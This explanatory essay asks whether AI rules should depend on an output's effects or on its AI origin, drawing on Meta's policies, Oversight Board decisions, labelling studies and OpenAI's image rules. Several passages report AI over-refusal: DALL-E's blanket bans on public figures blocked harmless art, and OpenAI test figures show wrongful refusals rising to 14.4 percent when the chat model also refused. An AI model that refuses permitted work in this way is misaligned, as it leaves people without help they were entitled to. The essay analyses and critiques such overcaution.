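# Should an AI assistant's rules depend on what an output does or on the fact that AI made it?

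## The two kinds of rule and how to tell them apart

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, respond to requests in ordinary language with text, and many can also make images or speech. The companies that build them set rules for what they should do. Some rules are based on the harm an output could do. For example, an assistant should not give a stranger working instructions for a bomb, which would be just as dangerous if a person had written them. Other rules are based on the fact that the assistant is a machine. A company may require its assistant to tell people that it is a machine, or forbid it to imitate a real singer's voice, though human impressionists do that for a living.

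An effects-based (or harm-based) rule forbids or allows an output according to the harm it is likely to do, whoever made it. An origin-based (or provenance-based) rule applies because an AI made the output, so the same output from a person would be treated differently. The two kinds of rule often agree, but they differ on satire, fiction and imitation, which people make freely and mostly without harm, and which an AI can also make.

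*Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) makes a clear argument for looking only at effects, and concludes that social media platforms don't need special rules for AI-made posts. One of its cases starts from a mistake by Google's AI search summaries, which in May 2024 repeated advice attributed to Berkeley geologists to eat a small rock every day. Suppose one user makes up a sentence giving that advice and another copies the same sentence from a chatbot. Because the posts are identical, readers who don't know where they came from are as likely to laugh at one as the other, and as likely to believe it. A platform that removes one therefore has no good reason to keep the other. The paper makes the same argument about a faked recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud and about sexual deepfakes (realistic images, recordings or videos, made or altered by AI, of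 real people doing or saying things they did not).

People who make this argument acknowledge that it depends on the audience not knowing that a machine produced the recording. Once they know, they may take it for satire or a failed hoax, and it does less damage. Even then, the difference is in the recording's effect.

### Trigger and rationale

A rule's trigger is the feature of a request or output that makes the rule apply, and its rationale is the reason someone gives for having it. The two are easy to confuse. Meta, the owner of Facebook, once had a rule against misleading videos that covered only those made with AI. AI origin was part of the trigger, but the rationale was to prevent deception, and a skilled human editor can also make a deceptive video.

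A rule like that is a proxy rule. Its trigger is an easily seen feature that stands in for a harm that is hard to judge, much as speed limits use speed to stand in for dangerous driving. A proxy rule triggered by AI origin counts as origin-based, even if every reason for it concerns harm, because the trigger decides which outputs the rule covers. But critics can still test it against its rationale by looking for hand-made fakes it misses and for over-refusals, where an assistant declines a request although the rationale gives no reason to. They can't criticize a rule in this way if its rationale is also about origin, such as that people deserve to know when they are talking to a machine.

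The wording of a rule can mislead about which kind it is. In 2024 YouTube had a clause about video that someone had "technically manipulated or doctored", which sounds like a rule about technology. But the clause applied only where the video might pose a serious risk of egregious harm. YouTube used the same threshold for misinformation in general, so Fisher and colleagues accept the clause as consistent. They criticise X for promising to lean towards removal in borderline cases of "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context media". That criticism seems only half fair, because X's words also cover a clip that someone cut misleadingly by hand, or a genuine photograph with a false caption. The extra strictness depends more on whether a misleading post contains misleading media than on whether AI made it.

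### When everything is AI-made

A social media platform receives both human and machine work, so it can use AI origin to distinguish some posts from others. An assistant's outputs all come from a model, whether they are birthday poems, letters to the tax office or forged ransom notes, so a rule against AI-made content would forbid everything it writes. (Sometimes the user supplies the original words, and OpenAI lets its models translate or tidy certain text that they should not write from scratch.) An origin-based rule for an assistant therefore needs some further feature to distinguish one output from another, and it takes one of three forms.

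A rule based on the fact that AI made the output can ban a class of content that people may lawfully make themselves. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had safeguards to decline requests for pictures of real people, including election candidates, while newspaper cartoonists still drew them.

A rule based on AI origin can be a disclosure rule, which allows the output but requires that people be told that AI made it or is speaking. Fisher and colleagues oppose special bans but support labels. A reader of an essay disputing climate change wants to know whether an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a chatbot wrote it, and they see labelling as a way to serve this long-standing interest in knowing the source when the source may be AI.

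A rule that depends on AI authorship can also be stricter than the rule a person would face. Fisher and colleagues give an argument for this in the same paper, although it conflicts with their slogan of neutrality. They hold that harm alone does not justify taking down a person's post. The speaker must also have breached a duty, by causing the harm deliberately, recklessly or negligently, because speakers have rights that a platform should respect. A bot, meaning an account that posts without a human's continual involvement, has no such rights, so the platform only has to weigh the audience's interest in seeing the material against the interests of those it would hurt. That makes restriction easier to defend. It is doubtful how far this argument applies to assistants, because an assistant usually writes at the request of a person, who does have an interest in speaking. A user who wants help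 with a rude limerick about a senator is more like a writer with a new tool than a bot running on its own.

### A substitution test

The rock example suggests a way to sort rules. If a rule would forbid the same artefact even if a person had made it by hand, it is not origin-based. If it would allow the handmade version, or demand less of it, the rule depends at least partly on origin.

Anyone can apply this test literally on a platform, because the platform's rules cover both people and bots. A company's rules for its own model apply only to that model, so a literal reading would make all of them origin-based, including the bomb rule. The fair comparison is with a human in the assistant's position, such as a ghostwriter who gets the same request from the same stranger and knows no more about that stranger than the assistant does. The test is then whether the reason for the rule would also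 be a reason for the ghostwriter to decline.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes two cases useful for trying the test. In the first, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The assistant should decline and offer other help with the claim, and so should the ghostwriter, so the rule does not depend on origin. In the second, a user wants an explicit story about two people having sex on a train. By default the assistant should write something "non-graphic but still steamy", although novelists may lawfully write the explicit version. This restriction may reflect uncertainty about the user's age rather than the fact that AI wrote the story. OpenAI also said that it was exploring ways to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts", and a ghostwriter who could not tell whether the client was forty or thirteen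 might hold back too. The test has to keep the imagined human's knowledge fixed because the answer depends on it.

Some rules belong to neither kind. If a user announces a plan to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume, the assistant should refuse, although it should answer the same question from someone who shows no such intent. The formula is in any school textbook, so refusing prevents very little, and likely harm is not really the reason for the rule. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping would be "an implicit endorsement" of the plan. A human engineer should refuse for the same reason, so the rule is not about AI origin either.

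The test also ignores volume, because it compares one artefact with another. A ghostwriter finishes a few pieces a week, while an assistant can answer the same request for a great many people in an afternoon. Fisher and colleagues accept that AI makes realistic fakes much easier to produce, but argue that the technology changes neither the duty nor the harm. Someone who thinks volume does change the harm may still want a special rule for AI. The test would correctly classify that rule as origin-based, but judging whether the worry behind it is sound requires looking at the rationale.

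### The mayor's water tower

Suppose someone wants a made-up quotation from the mayor of a small town: "I sold the water tower to pay for my boat." It could appear in a press statement on forged council letterhead, sent to the local paper the week before an election, or in a humour column with "Parody" printed across the top. In the table, the effects-based rule forbids inventions that are likely to do serious harm, and the origin-based rule forbids an AI from making up quotations for real people.

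| The invented quotation | A person writes it | An AI writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged press statement | Effects-based: forbids. Origin-based: does not apply. | Effects-based: forbids. Origin-based: forbids. |
| Labelled parody | Effects-based: allows. Origin-based: does not apply. | Effects-based: allows. Origin-based: forbids. |

Only the writer changes across each row, so the effects-based verdict stays the same. Everything an assistant writes falls in the right-hand column, where both rules give the same verdict on the forgery and differ only on the parody.

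The milder forms of origin-based rule handle that last cell differently. A disclosure rule would let the assistant write the parody as long as readers learn that an AI wrote it. Labeling it "Parody" would not be enough, because readers would learn that the quotation is false but not who made it up. Labeling it only "AI-generated" would be worse. Fisher and colleagues point out that people often expect language models to produce truths, so this label may give readers a reason to believe the text, and some would assume that the AI had looked up the boat. A disclosure rule on its own would also allow the forged statement if it had a notice at the bottom, which the forger would delete. A rule that held AI to a stricter standard than human writers would probably allow the water tower joke, but it might block a drier joke that a hurried reader could believe, even though a human columnist would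 get the benefit of the doubt.

An effects-based rule doesn't automatically allow labeled material either. Someone can crop the heading off a parody and share the rest as news, and whoever applies the rule has to guess how likely that is. Some material is also harmful however it is labeled. A sexual deepfake would humiliate the mayor even if every viewer knew it was fake.

### Where a company can put a rule

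A company can place the same rule at several points, and the information available differs a great deal from one to the next.

The usage policy is the contract that governs what customers may do with the models. It can cover conduct that never appears in a conversation, such as mailing the forged statement to the newspaper. The company can enforce it through monitoring, complaints and action against accounts, though much of this comes too late to help the mayor.

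A model specification is a company's published account of how its models should behave, which it uses to guide training and testing. The company writes it before any particular request exists, so it can cover only types of request and worked examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document's main readers as humans, who need a text they can argue about, and separates it from the usage policies, which set out what OpenAI expects of people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The latest version came on 29 October 2026 with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which arranges the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value covers both firm safety boundaries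 and the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, so it includes fixed rules and case-by-case judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. For the same reason, the parody would make a better example than the forged letterhead, where the answer is obvious.

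Training turns the written rule into habits. The company can choose the training examples, but they cannot cover every situation, and the model may behave wrongly in the situations they miss. OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently elsewhere.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Whoever writes it knows the product, and a humour magazine and a town hall press office could reasonably want different instructions about invented quotations. But the writer does not know what any given user will ask. An output filter is a separate, final check on the finished text or image. Even that may not be enough, because the sentence about the boat is the same in the forgery and in the parody, and a user who asks for the sentence alone can add the letterhead later.

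OpenAI explains that an assistant can observe only what is in the conversation, and rarely knows the user's intent, what will happen to the output, or what safeguards exist outside the model. Fisher and colleagues object to origin-based bans partly because platforms are bad at detecting AI-made posts, but a platform can watch a post spread and see how people respond. An assistant's maker is in the opposite position, because it knows the origin of every output for certain but has to guess at the effects.

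### The reasons people give

On the effects-based side, Fisher and colleagues argue that content should be removed because of the harm it does, and that victims suffer the same harm whether a person or an AI made it. They add that banning content because AI made it would also remove satire, art and explanation that people have an interest in making and seeing. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI appeals to intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people to create "without arbitrary restrictions".

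The most common reason for origin-based rules is that AI has made convincing fakes plentiful and easy to produce. Another is that people want to know whether a person or a machine is speaking to them, and a third is that a machine has no speech rights of its own to weigh against a rule. In an essay on its Spec, OpenAI supports specific rules of any kind on the practical ground that they make behaviour more predictable when a model lacks context. A company also has its own position to protect, and OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the three goals at the start of the Spec.

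## Meta's rule on AI-altered video and its move to labels

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second video in which President Joe Biden seemed to grope his adult granddaughter. The footage was genuine and came from October 2022, when the two went to vote together. Biden put an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she asked him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment when his hand touched her. The user added a song with a sexual lyric and a caption that called Biden a "sick pedophile". Other copies of the loop had gone viral that January, but this post got fewer than 30 views.

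Another user reported the post and, when Meta left it up, appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's broader recommendations.

Meta's manipulated media policy at the time set two main conditions for removing a video. It had to be made or altered with AI, and it had to be likely to convince an average person that someone had said words they never said. The Biden clip met neither condition, because its maker had used ordinary editing and it misrepresented something Biden did rather than said. The Oversight Board's decision of 5 February, *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), therefore upheld Meta's choice to leave the post up. Most members also thought the looping was so obvious that no one would miss the editing. Some wanted the post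 removed anyway, since viewers might take the clip as evidence of a serious crime.

The Board nevertheless thought the policy was bad, "inappropriately focused on how content has been created" and unclear about what harm Meta wanted to prevent. Meta explained that when it wrote the rule, videos of people speaking were the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. So the condition about words was a proxy, and the Board doubted that it still fitted now that people could easily fake actions too. The experts and commenters who advised the Board agreed almost unanimously that the rule shouldn't depend on whether AI was used. Edits made without AI were more common, since most phones can make them, and not necessarily less misleading. Meta also had no feasible way to tell AI alterations from other kinds at scale, which is a serious problem for a proxy rule because its trigger is supposed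 to be easy to see.

One passage of the decision, however, gives some support to rules based on how content is made. The Board observed that moderators run less risk of bias when they judge how a message was made than when they judge the message itself. A moderator can establish that a clip loops without holding any opinion of Biden. But that is also true of a loop made with scissors and tape, so the observation supports a rule about disguised alteration with any tool.

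The Board recommended that Meta extend the policy to audio, to content showing people doing things they never did, and to content altered by any method. It wanted a single policy that named the harms it was meant to prevent, such as interference with voting, because it did not think misleading people was enough reason by itself to restrict speech. It also asked Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and instead to label it as significantly altered and possibly misleading. It left photographs out for the time being because there were so many that Meta might catch only a small portion, and people might then trust the rest. In CyberScoop's article *Meta's Oversight Board slams company policies for manipulated media*, David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the preference for labels but said that "applying labels too broadly may fatigue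 users".

### From removal to "Made with AI"

Meta accepted all three recommendations, and the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* welcomed this. But Meta's ordinary label read "Made with AI", and Meta applied it when its systems found technical signs of AI in a file or when the uploader disclosed using it. The Board had asked for a warning about significant alteration by any method. Meta had moved the test for AI use from its removal rule to its labelling rule. Meta also planned a more prominent label for especially deceptive material, which was closer to the Board's request, but most users would see the ordinary label.

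Meta began labelling in May 2024, and photographers soon found "Made with AI" on their photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, was among those who complained, according to The Jerusalem Post. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests by the photography site PetaPixel, in which removing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative fill tool was enough to trigger the label. Photoshop records the use of that tool in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the picture), which Meta's systems read. Removing the same speck with the older clone tool, which copies neighbouring pixels, would have produced the same photograph without a label.

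In the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta concedes that the label was applied to content with minor edits and surprised many creators. In July 2024 the company changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for details. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that this would still "punish" photographers who use Photoshop more than it would punish people who generate whole pictures. That seems right as long as the label depends on metadata, because anyone who wants to hide their use of AI can remove the metadata. In September Meta moved the label into a menu for images that were only edited with AI, but kept it visible on generated ones.

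### The Board's rulings of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Meta had three labels. "AI info" shows that AI was involved. "High Risk" is for digitally created or altered material that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important, and "High Risk AI" is for the same kind of material when there are reliable signs of AI. Meta tells people that content with the "High Risk" label "may have been" digitally created or altered to seem real, and that content with the "High Risk AI" label "was", with AI.

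The Oversight Board's June 2025 decision, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, concerned a two-minute recording in which two politicians seemed to plan electoral fraud. A rival party's news outlet, with about four million followers, had posted it less than two weeks before the vote. Meta put the High Risk label on some posts with the recording but missed this one, which got about 200,000 views. Meta told the Board that it didn't automatically label every copy because some posts might be debunking the recording. The Board was unconvinced. A debunker's copy doesn't deceive anyone, but it is just as fake, so a label stating only that the audio may be fake would be accurate on both the original post and the debunker's. The Board also found that Meta hadn't translated its labels into Sorani Kurdish, the language of many of the voters, and that Meta could automatically detect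 AI only in still images.

In November 2025 the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* held that Meta should have applied the same High Risk label to a fake that needed no AI. After police arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, and sent him to The Hague, someone took footage of a protest in Serbia, added chants of "Duterte" and a patriotic Filipino song, and wrote "Netherland" across it. The old policy would have ignored this video, and the Biden decision had asked Meta to change that. The Board also asked Meta to explain its labels publicly, noting that the most detailed description of them was in the Board's own decisions. Meta (2025) classified this request as "Work Meta Already Does".

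Two days into the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted AI-made footage of wrecked buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no one at Meta reviewed it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (March 2026) required a High Risk AI label and recommended that Meta write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. This seems at first to reverse the Board's advice from two years earlier, when it told Meta not to treat AI as special.

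The Board explains that labels and records of origin are useful to people even when nobody is trying to deceive them, so putting the rules for them inside a misinformation policy confuses two aims. It now accepts using a video's origin to decide what viewers are told, but it still bases removal on harm. It found that the Haifa video did not qualify for removal because the video was unlikely to cause imminent violence, and repeated that being misleading is not enough. Some members also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of high-risk posts, which labels alone don't do.

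The September 2026 rulings fit that division. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a British local politician, citing hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). A second order covered a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). But the Board also wanted Meta to give priority to AI content when users report it (Bell, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, 2026). Meta would then review a post sooner because AI made it, but would still decide what to do with it based on the harm. In December, the Board let Meta leave up an AI-made video of a Buddhist monk asking for support on a peace march, and asked for better signals that such a video could be part of a scam (Oversight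 Board, *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content*, 2026).

Other platforms have mostly adopted a similar mixture. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues searched the public pages of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly addressed AI-made content, and the most common measures were to apply existing content rules to it and to ask for disclosure.

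### Does AI make fakes worse?

The argument for technology-neutral rules is that a rule aimed at AI misses deceptive looped video made without it, catches harmless AI retouching, and lets people who want to deceive switch to a tool the rule doesn't cover. The best reply is that AI changes how many fakes there are and how convincing they are, even if a given fake does the same damage whether or not AI made it. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters got phone calls in which a cloned Biden voice urged them not to vote. PolitiFact reported that the man who made the audio, a street magician from New Orleans, said it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

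Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested this worry against the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world and sorted them by whether someone had meant to deceive. For each case that was meant to deceive, they estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor.

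In 39 of the 78 cases they found no deceptive intent. Journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis had typed messages for a clone of his voice to read to voters. These 39 cases weren't all harmless, since they also include chatbots that answered voters' questions wrongly. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making the content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the videos in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. Four of the 78 cases were financial scams, and without them the non-deceptive share is 39 of 74.

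Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count of misinformation about the 2024 US election by the News Literacy Project, an American education group. The group found "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or miscaptioning, seven times as often as AI-made content. They attribute this to false material being harder to distribute than to make, and to it mostly persuading people who already agree with it.

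This is good evidence that AI was not necessary for the election fakes that people noticed in 2024. It is weaker evidence about whether AI increases the number of fakes. A database of known cases leaves out any that nobody spotted, and a few hundred dollars is trivial for a political party but a real obstacle for a teenager who could make fifty recordings in an evening with AI. The review also looks at intent and cost but doesn't measure how many votes or opinions any fake changed, and AI tools have improved since it was done.

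*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the explanation. It finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit legal and reputational risk, and that social context decides whether their material spreads. If so, deceptive deepfakes may be rare partly because of the rules and norms that the technology-neutral side would drop.

The argument from realism is stronger for fraud. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024) describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who transferred $25 million to criminals after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Simple edits such as jump cuts could not have produced that call. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude scams from their own argument because more sophisticated video could make them more convincing. Even so, deepfakes accounted for only 2.6 percent of online fraud in 2023 in the figures Ball cites, up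 from 0.2 percent the year before. A rule against fraud would also cover the Hong Kong call without mentioning AI.

The other part of the reply concerns evidence. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran, which forensic analysts later judged to be probably AI-made. The attack had really happened. An effects-based rule gives little reason to object, since viewers came to believe something true, but they wrongly thought they were watching a recording. Viewers want to know whether a camera recorded the event, and this seems the best reason for caring about origin as such. It isn't quite a reason for caring about AI, though, because a staged video with actors isn't a recording of the event either.

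### What labels do to the people who read them

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2024), by Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, distinguishes labels that describe how something was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Meta's "AI info" label describes how something was made, while its high-risk labels also warn that it may mislead. A label based only on the use of AI would mark a photograph that had one speck removed by generative fill, which deceives nobody, and miss the Serbian protest video, which deceived people without AI. A company that uses one phrase for both purposes will insult photographers or reassure people who see fakes made without AI.

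The four tested both kinds of label with Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), two experiments in which a total of 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-made images. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, which was the right result here because every image was misleading. But labels that only said AI had generated the image did little to change whether people said they would engage with the post.

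A label that makes people doubt an item has the wrong result when the item is true. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline false had an effect about three times as large. Much of the effect of the "AI-generated" label came from participants assuming that AI had done all the work without a human, the same assumption that annoyed the photographers.

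Labels seem to have very little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw an author label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views moved. That is reasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. The value of a photograph of rubble as evidence, however, depends on where it came from.

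The Board's fear about unlabelled items has some support from research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand tested the effect of putting warnings on some false headlines. When no headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of the false ones. When some did, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of the false headlines with warnings and 36.2 percent of those without. These were warnings of falsehood, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI labels. But labels on some videos could plausibly make unlabelled ones seem more credible in the same way, especially if most of the AI-made video on a platform has no label, as was the case at Meta.

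### Marks inside the file, and the laws that require them

Meta's labels depend on marks that someone else puts in the file. One kind is content credentials, a signed record of which tool made or edited the file, attached to it under a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. Anyone with the right software can check the signature and see whether someone has tampered with the record. But many tools don't attach one, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Another kind is a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that a detector can find but people can't see or hear. It survives copying better than a signed record does, though heavy editing can destroy it, and a detector usually recognises only the watermarks it was built for. With either method, a file without a mark may still be AI-made. Ball finds serious flaws in many of the proposed standards and doubts that anyone will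 ever authenticate everything online. In the Haifa case, the Oversight Board was concerned by reports that only some of the output of Meta's own AI tools carried credentials and the proper label.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes such marks mandatory. It began to apply on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market were given some extra months. Companies that provide generators must ensure that machines can detect their output as AI-made, unless the tool only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. That exception would cover the photographer's speck. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, but for evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed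 it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Article also covers telling people that they are talking to an AI. A voluntary code of practice provides the technical details. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined metadata with watermarks because neither is enough alone, and proposed an icon that distinguishes fully generated content from AI-assisted content.

China's rules go further. Gao and colleagues describe it as the only country that requires labels nationwide on all kinds of AI-generated content shared publicly online. Since September 2025, providers have had to add both visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms have had to check for the metadata and flag content they suspect is AI-made. Users may still ask a provider for a file without the visible label if they accept the duty to label it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Both systems are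 fully origin-based because even harmless output needs a mark, though neither forbids anyone to make the parody or the war footage.

American states have mostly tried to punish the people who spread election deepfakes. None of their statutes had been challenged in court by October 2023, when *Destined to Deceive*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, counted them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, later sued over California's 2024 law, partly because the disclaimer it required for parody would have filled his whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, comparing it to "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. He also held that federal law on platforms' liability overrode a companion statute that required platforms to remove such material. Kohls's challenge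 to a Minnesota law failed at an early stage on procedural grounds, so the courts have not settled the matter. California's law failed even though it was not limited to AI and covered all digitally created or modified media that looked authentic. *Destined to Deceive* had recommended asking instead what harm the creator or sharer could foresee in all the circumstances, and had opposed mandatory disclaimers.

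### What an assistant can take from this

A platform can compare the loop with the deepfake and check whether it treats them alike. An assistant's maker sees only a request and its own model's output, so for an assistant, neutrality has to mean applying the substitution test, with a careful human editor in the ghostwriter's place. The foreseeable-harm test suits this position better than Meta's tests do, because it starts from what the creator could know. The editor should refuse a request for a recording of two named politicians plotting fraud if nothing marks it as a joke and the vote is twelve days away. The same editor would gladly help the candidate with laryngitis, whereas an assistant with a flat rule against cloning politicians' voices would refuse both requests.

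A rule that depends on whether AI made something is harder to apply to assistants that can operate software. If asked, such an assistant could use an ordinary video editor to loop seven seconds of Biden, and all the footage would still come from a camera. A rule that forbids only generated or synthetic video would allow this. If the company's reason for the rule is to prevent deception, this is the same gap that the Board found in Meta's policy, and a rule about the video's effect would close it.

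The Board's preference for labels over removal applies less easily to an assistant. The Board reasoned that a company should use the least restrictive measure that works, and that deleting posts can feed accusations of a cover-up. An assistant that declines a request deletes nothing, and the user can still make the content another way. So Meta could be right to leave the Biden clip up, and an assistant could also be right not to make it. The California ruling also has limited bearing on an assistant, because the First Amendment restrains governments and leaves a company free to set stricter rules for its own model. Satirists still lose something when an assistant refuses their requests, but less than when a state fines them.

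Disclosure is easier for an assistant's maker than for any platform, because the maker can add a credential and a watermark when the output is created, as the Oversight Board asked Meta to do for its own tools. This works well for pictures, sound and video, but text loses its metadata as soon as someone pastes it elsewhere, and a short passage has little room for a watermark. A mark also does not make a harmful output safe to produce. A watermark in the robocall that cloned Biden's voice would have helped investigators, but voters who answered could not have heard it.

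An assistant can't watch a video spread or see who believes it, so one could argue that it should use AI-specific refusals as a proxy for a video's effects. That may be sensible for narrow classes such as realistic fake recordings of candidates, and the model wouldn't have to judge whose politics are true. For political uses of AI in general, the 78 cases give a rough idea of the drawbacks. A ban on all of them would have stopped the Venezuelan journalists' use of AI as well as 39 attempts to deceive, most of which someone could have made anyway for a few hundred dollars.

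## Images and videos of real people: OpenAI's changing rules

When OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to a wider public in July 2022, its content policy banned pictures of politicians, celebrities and all other public figures. The policy also banned users from uploading realistic faces, even their own, which OpenAI said was "to prevent deepfakes". Grimm (2026) reprints the 20 July version of the policy in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*.

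The ban depended on who the picture showed. It covered a kind portrait of a senator as well as a forged mugshot, even if the senator had given permission. Because the reason for the ban concerned harm, it was a proxy rule. It was also origin-based by the substitution test, since we don't expect portrait painters to avoid senators. Another rule required users to disclose that AI had made their images, but the ban applied even to images with that disclosure.

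A ban like that is easy to apply, which matters to a company that doesn't yet know what people will do with its new kind of tool. But it stops a lot of harmless work. Grimm's first request was for a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon, who was known for painting both popes and crucifixions. The system warned that the request might break the policy and that further violations could lead to suspension, but didn't name a rule. Grimm argues that such broad bans, which also covered protests and illness, go against the public interest in a democracy, and suspects that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. The breadth alone doesn't prove that, since a cautious company with weak filters might have written the same policy. OpenAI dropped the ban on uploading faces that September but kept blocking public figures in later versions of DALL-E.

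### The change of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a report on the generator's risks and safeguards, announced that the company would no longer block pictures of adult public figures. Instead, it would block certain kinds of picture, such as erotic or hateful ones, and let public figures opt out of being depicted. It would still block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. OpenAI hoped the change would help with education, history, satire and political speech.

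OpenAI's rule now depended on what the picture showed and whether the person in it was on a list of people who had objected. In the same release, OpenAI also added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist. That rule was not based on effects, since art students make such pictures all the time.

The fullest defence of the change is Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, describes a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. She argues that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses the employees never imagined. She also thinks it is a mistake to weigh small everyday benefits, such as a better joke picture, against the worst thing anyone could do with the same tool. She adds that people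 rarely count what they lose when a company refuses too much, because the pictures are never made.

The last of these arguments seems the strongest. A fake photograph of a senator in handcuffs makes the news, while a history teacher who can't get a picture of a president gives up, and nobody at OpenAI hears about it. The argument about who decides is weaker. A rule against harm leaves the company more to decide than a ban on images of famous people did, because someone has to settle what counts as harm.

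Jang writes that OpenAI did not want to decide who is "important enough" to count as a public figure, so it let anyone its models could depict join the opt-out list. She adds that refusals can be insulting. The model had previously declined to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that something was wrong with looking that way.

Critics mostly objected to how easy the new rule made deception. The technology site BGR said it was a problem that OpenAI would let ChatGPT make deepfakes "with such ease". The Decoder suggested that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors such as xAI, which imposed fewer restrictions. That pressure may explain the timing, but it doesn't show that Jang's reasons are bad. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the programmer Simon Willison found the policy much more permissive than DALL-E's and wondered whether "a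 stampede of public figures" would opt out.

Widespread opt-outs would defeat part of the policy's purpose, because OpenAI had named satire as one of the things it wanted to make possible. A senator who opts out blocks parodies as well as forgeries, and the politicians with the most to fear from satire have the strongest reason to opt out.

OpenAI's test results give some idea of the trade-off between harm and over-refusal. Outside testers produced thousands of conversations designed to get round the safeguards. With only the filters on prompts and finished images, 4.5 percent of results broke OpenAI's policies, and the wrongful refusal rate was 5.9 percent. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9 percent but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 percent. On prompts that reflected ordinary use, the wrongful refusal rate was only 0.7 percent. These figures cover all of OpenAI's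 image rules, and they count a refusal as wrongful only if the request complied with the policy, so refusing a harmless portrait of a senator would have counted as correct under the DALL-E policy.

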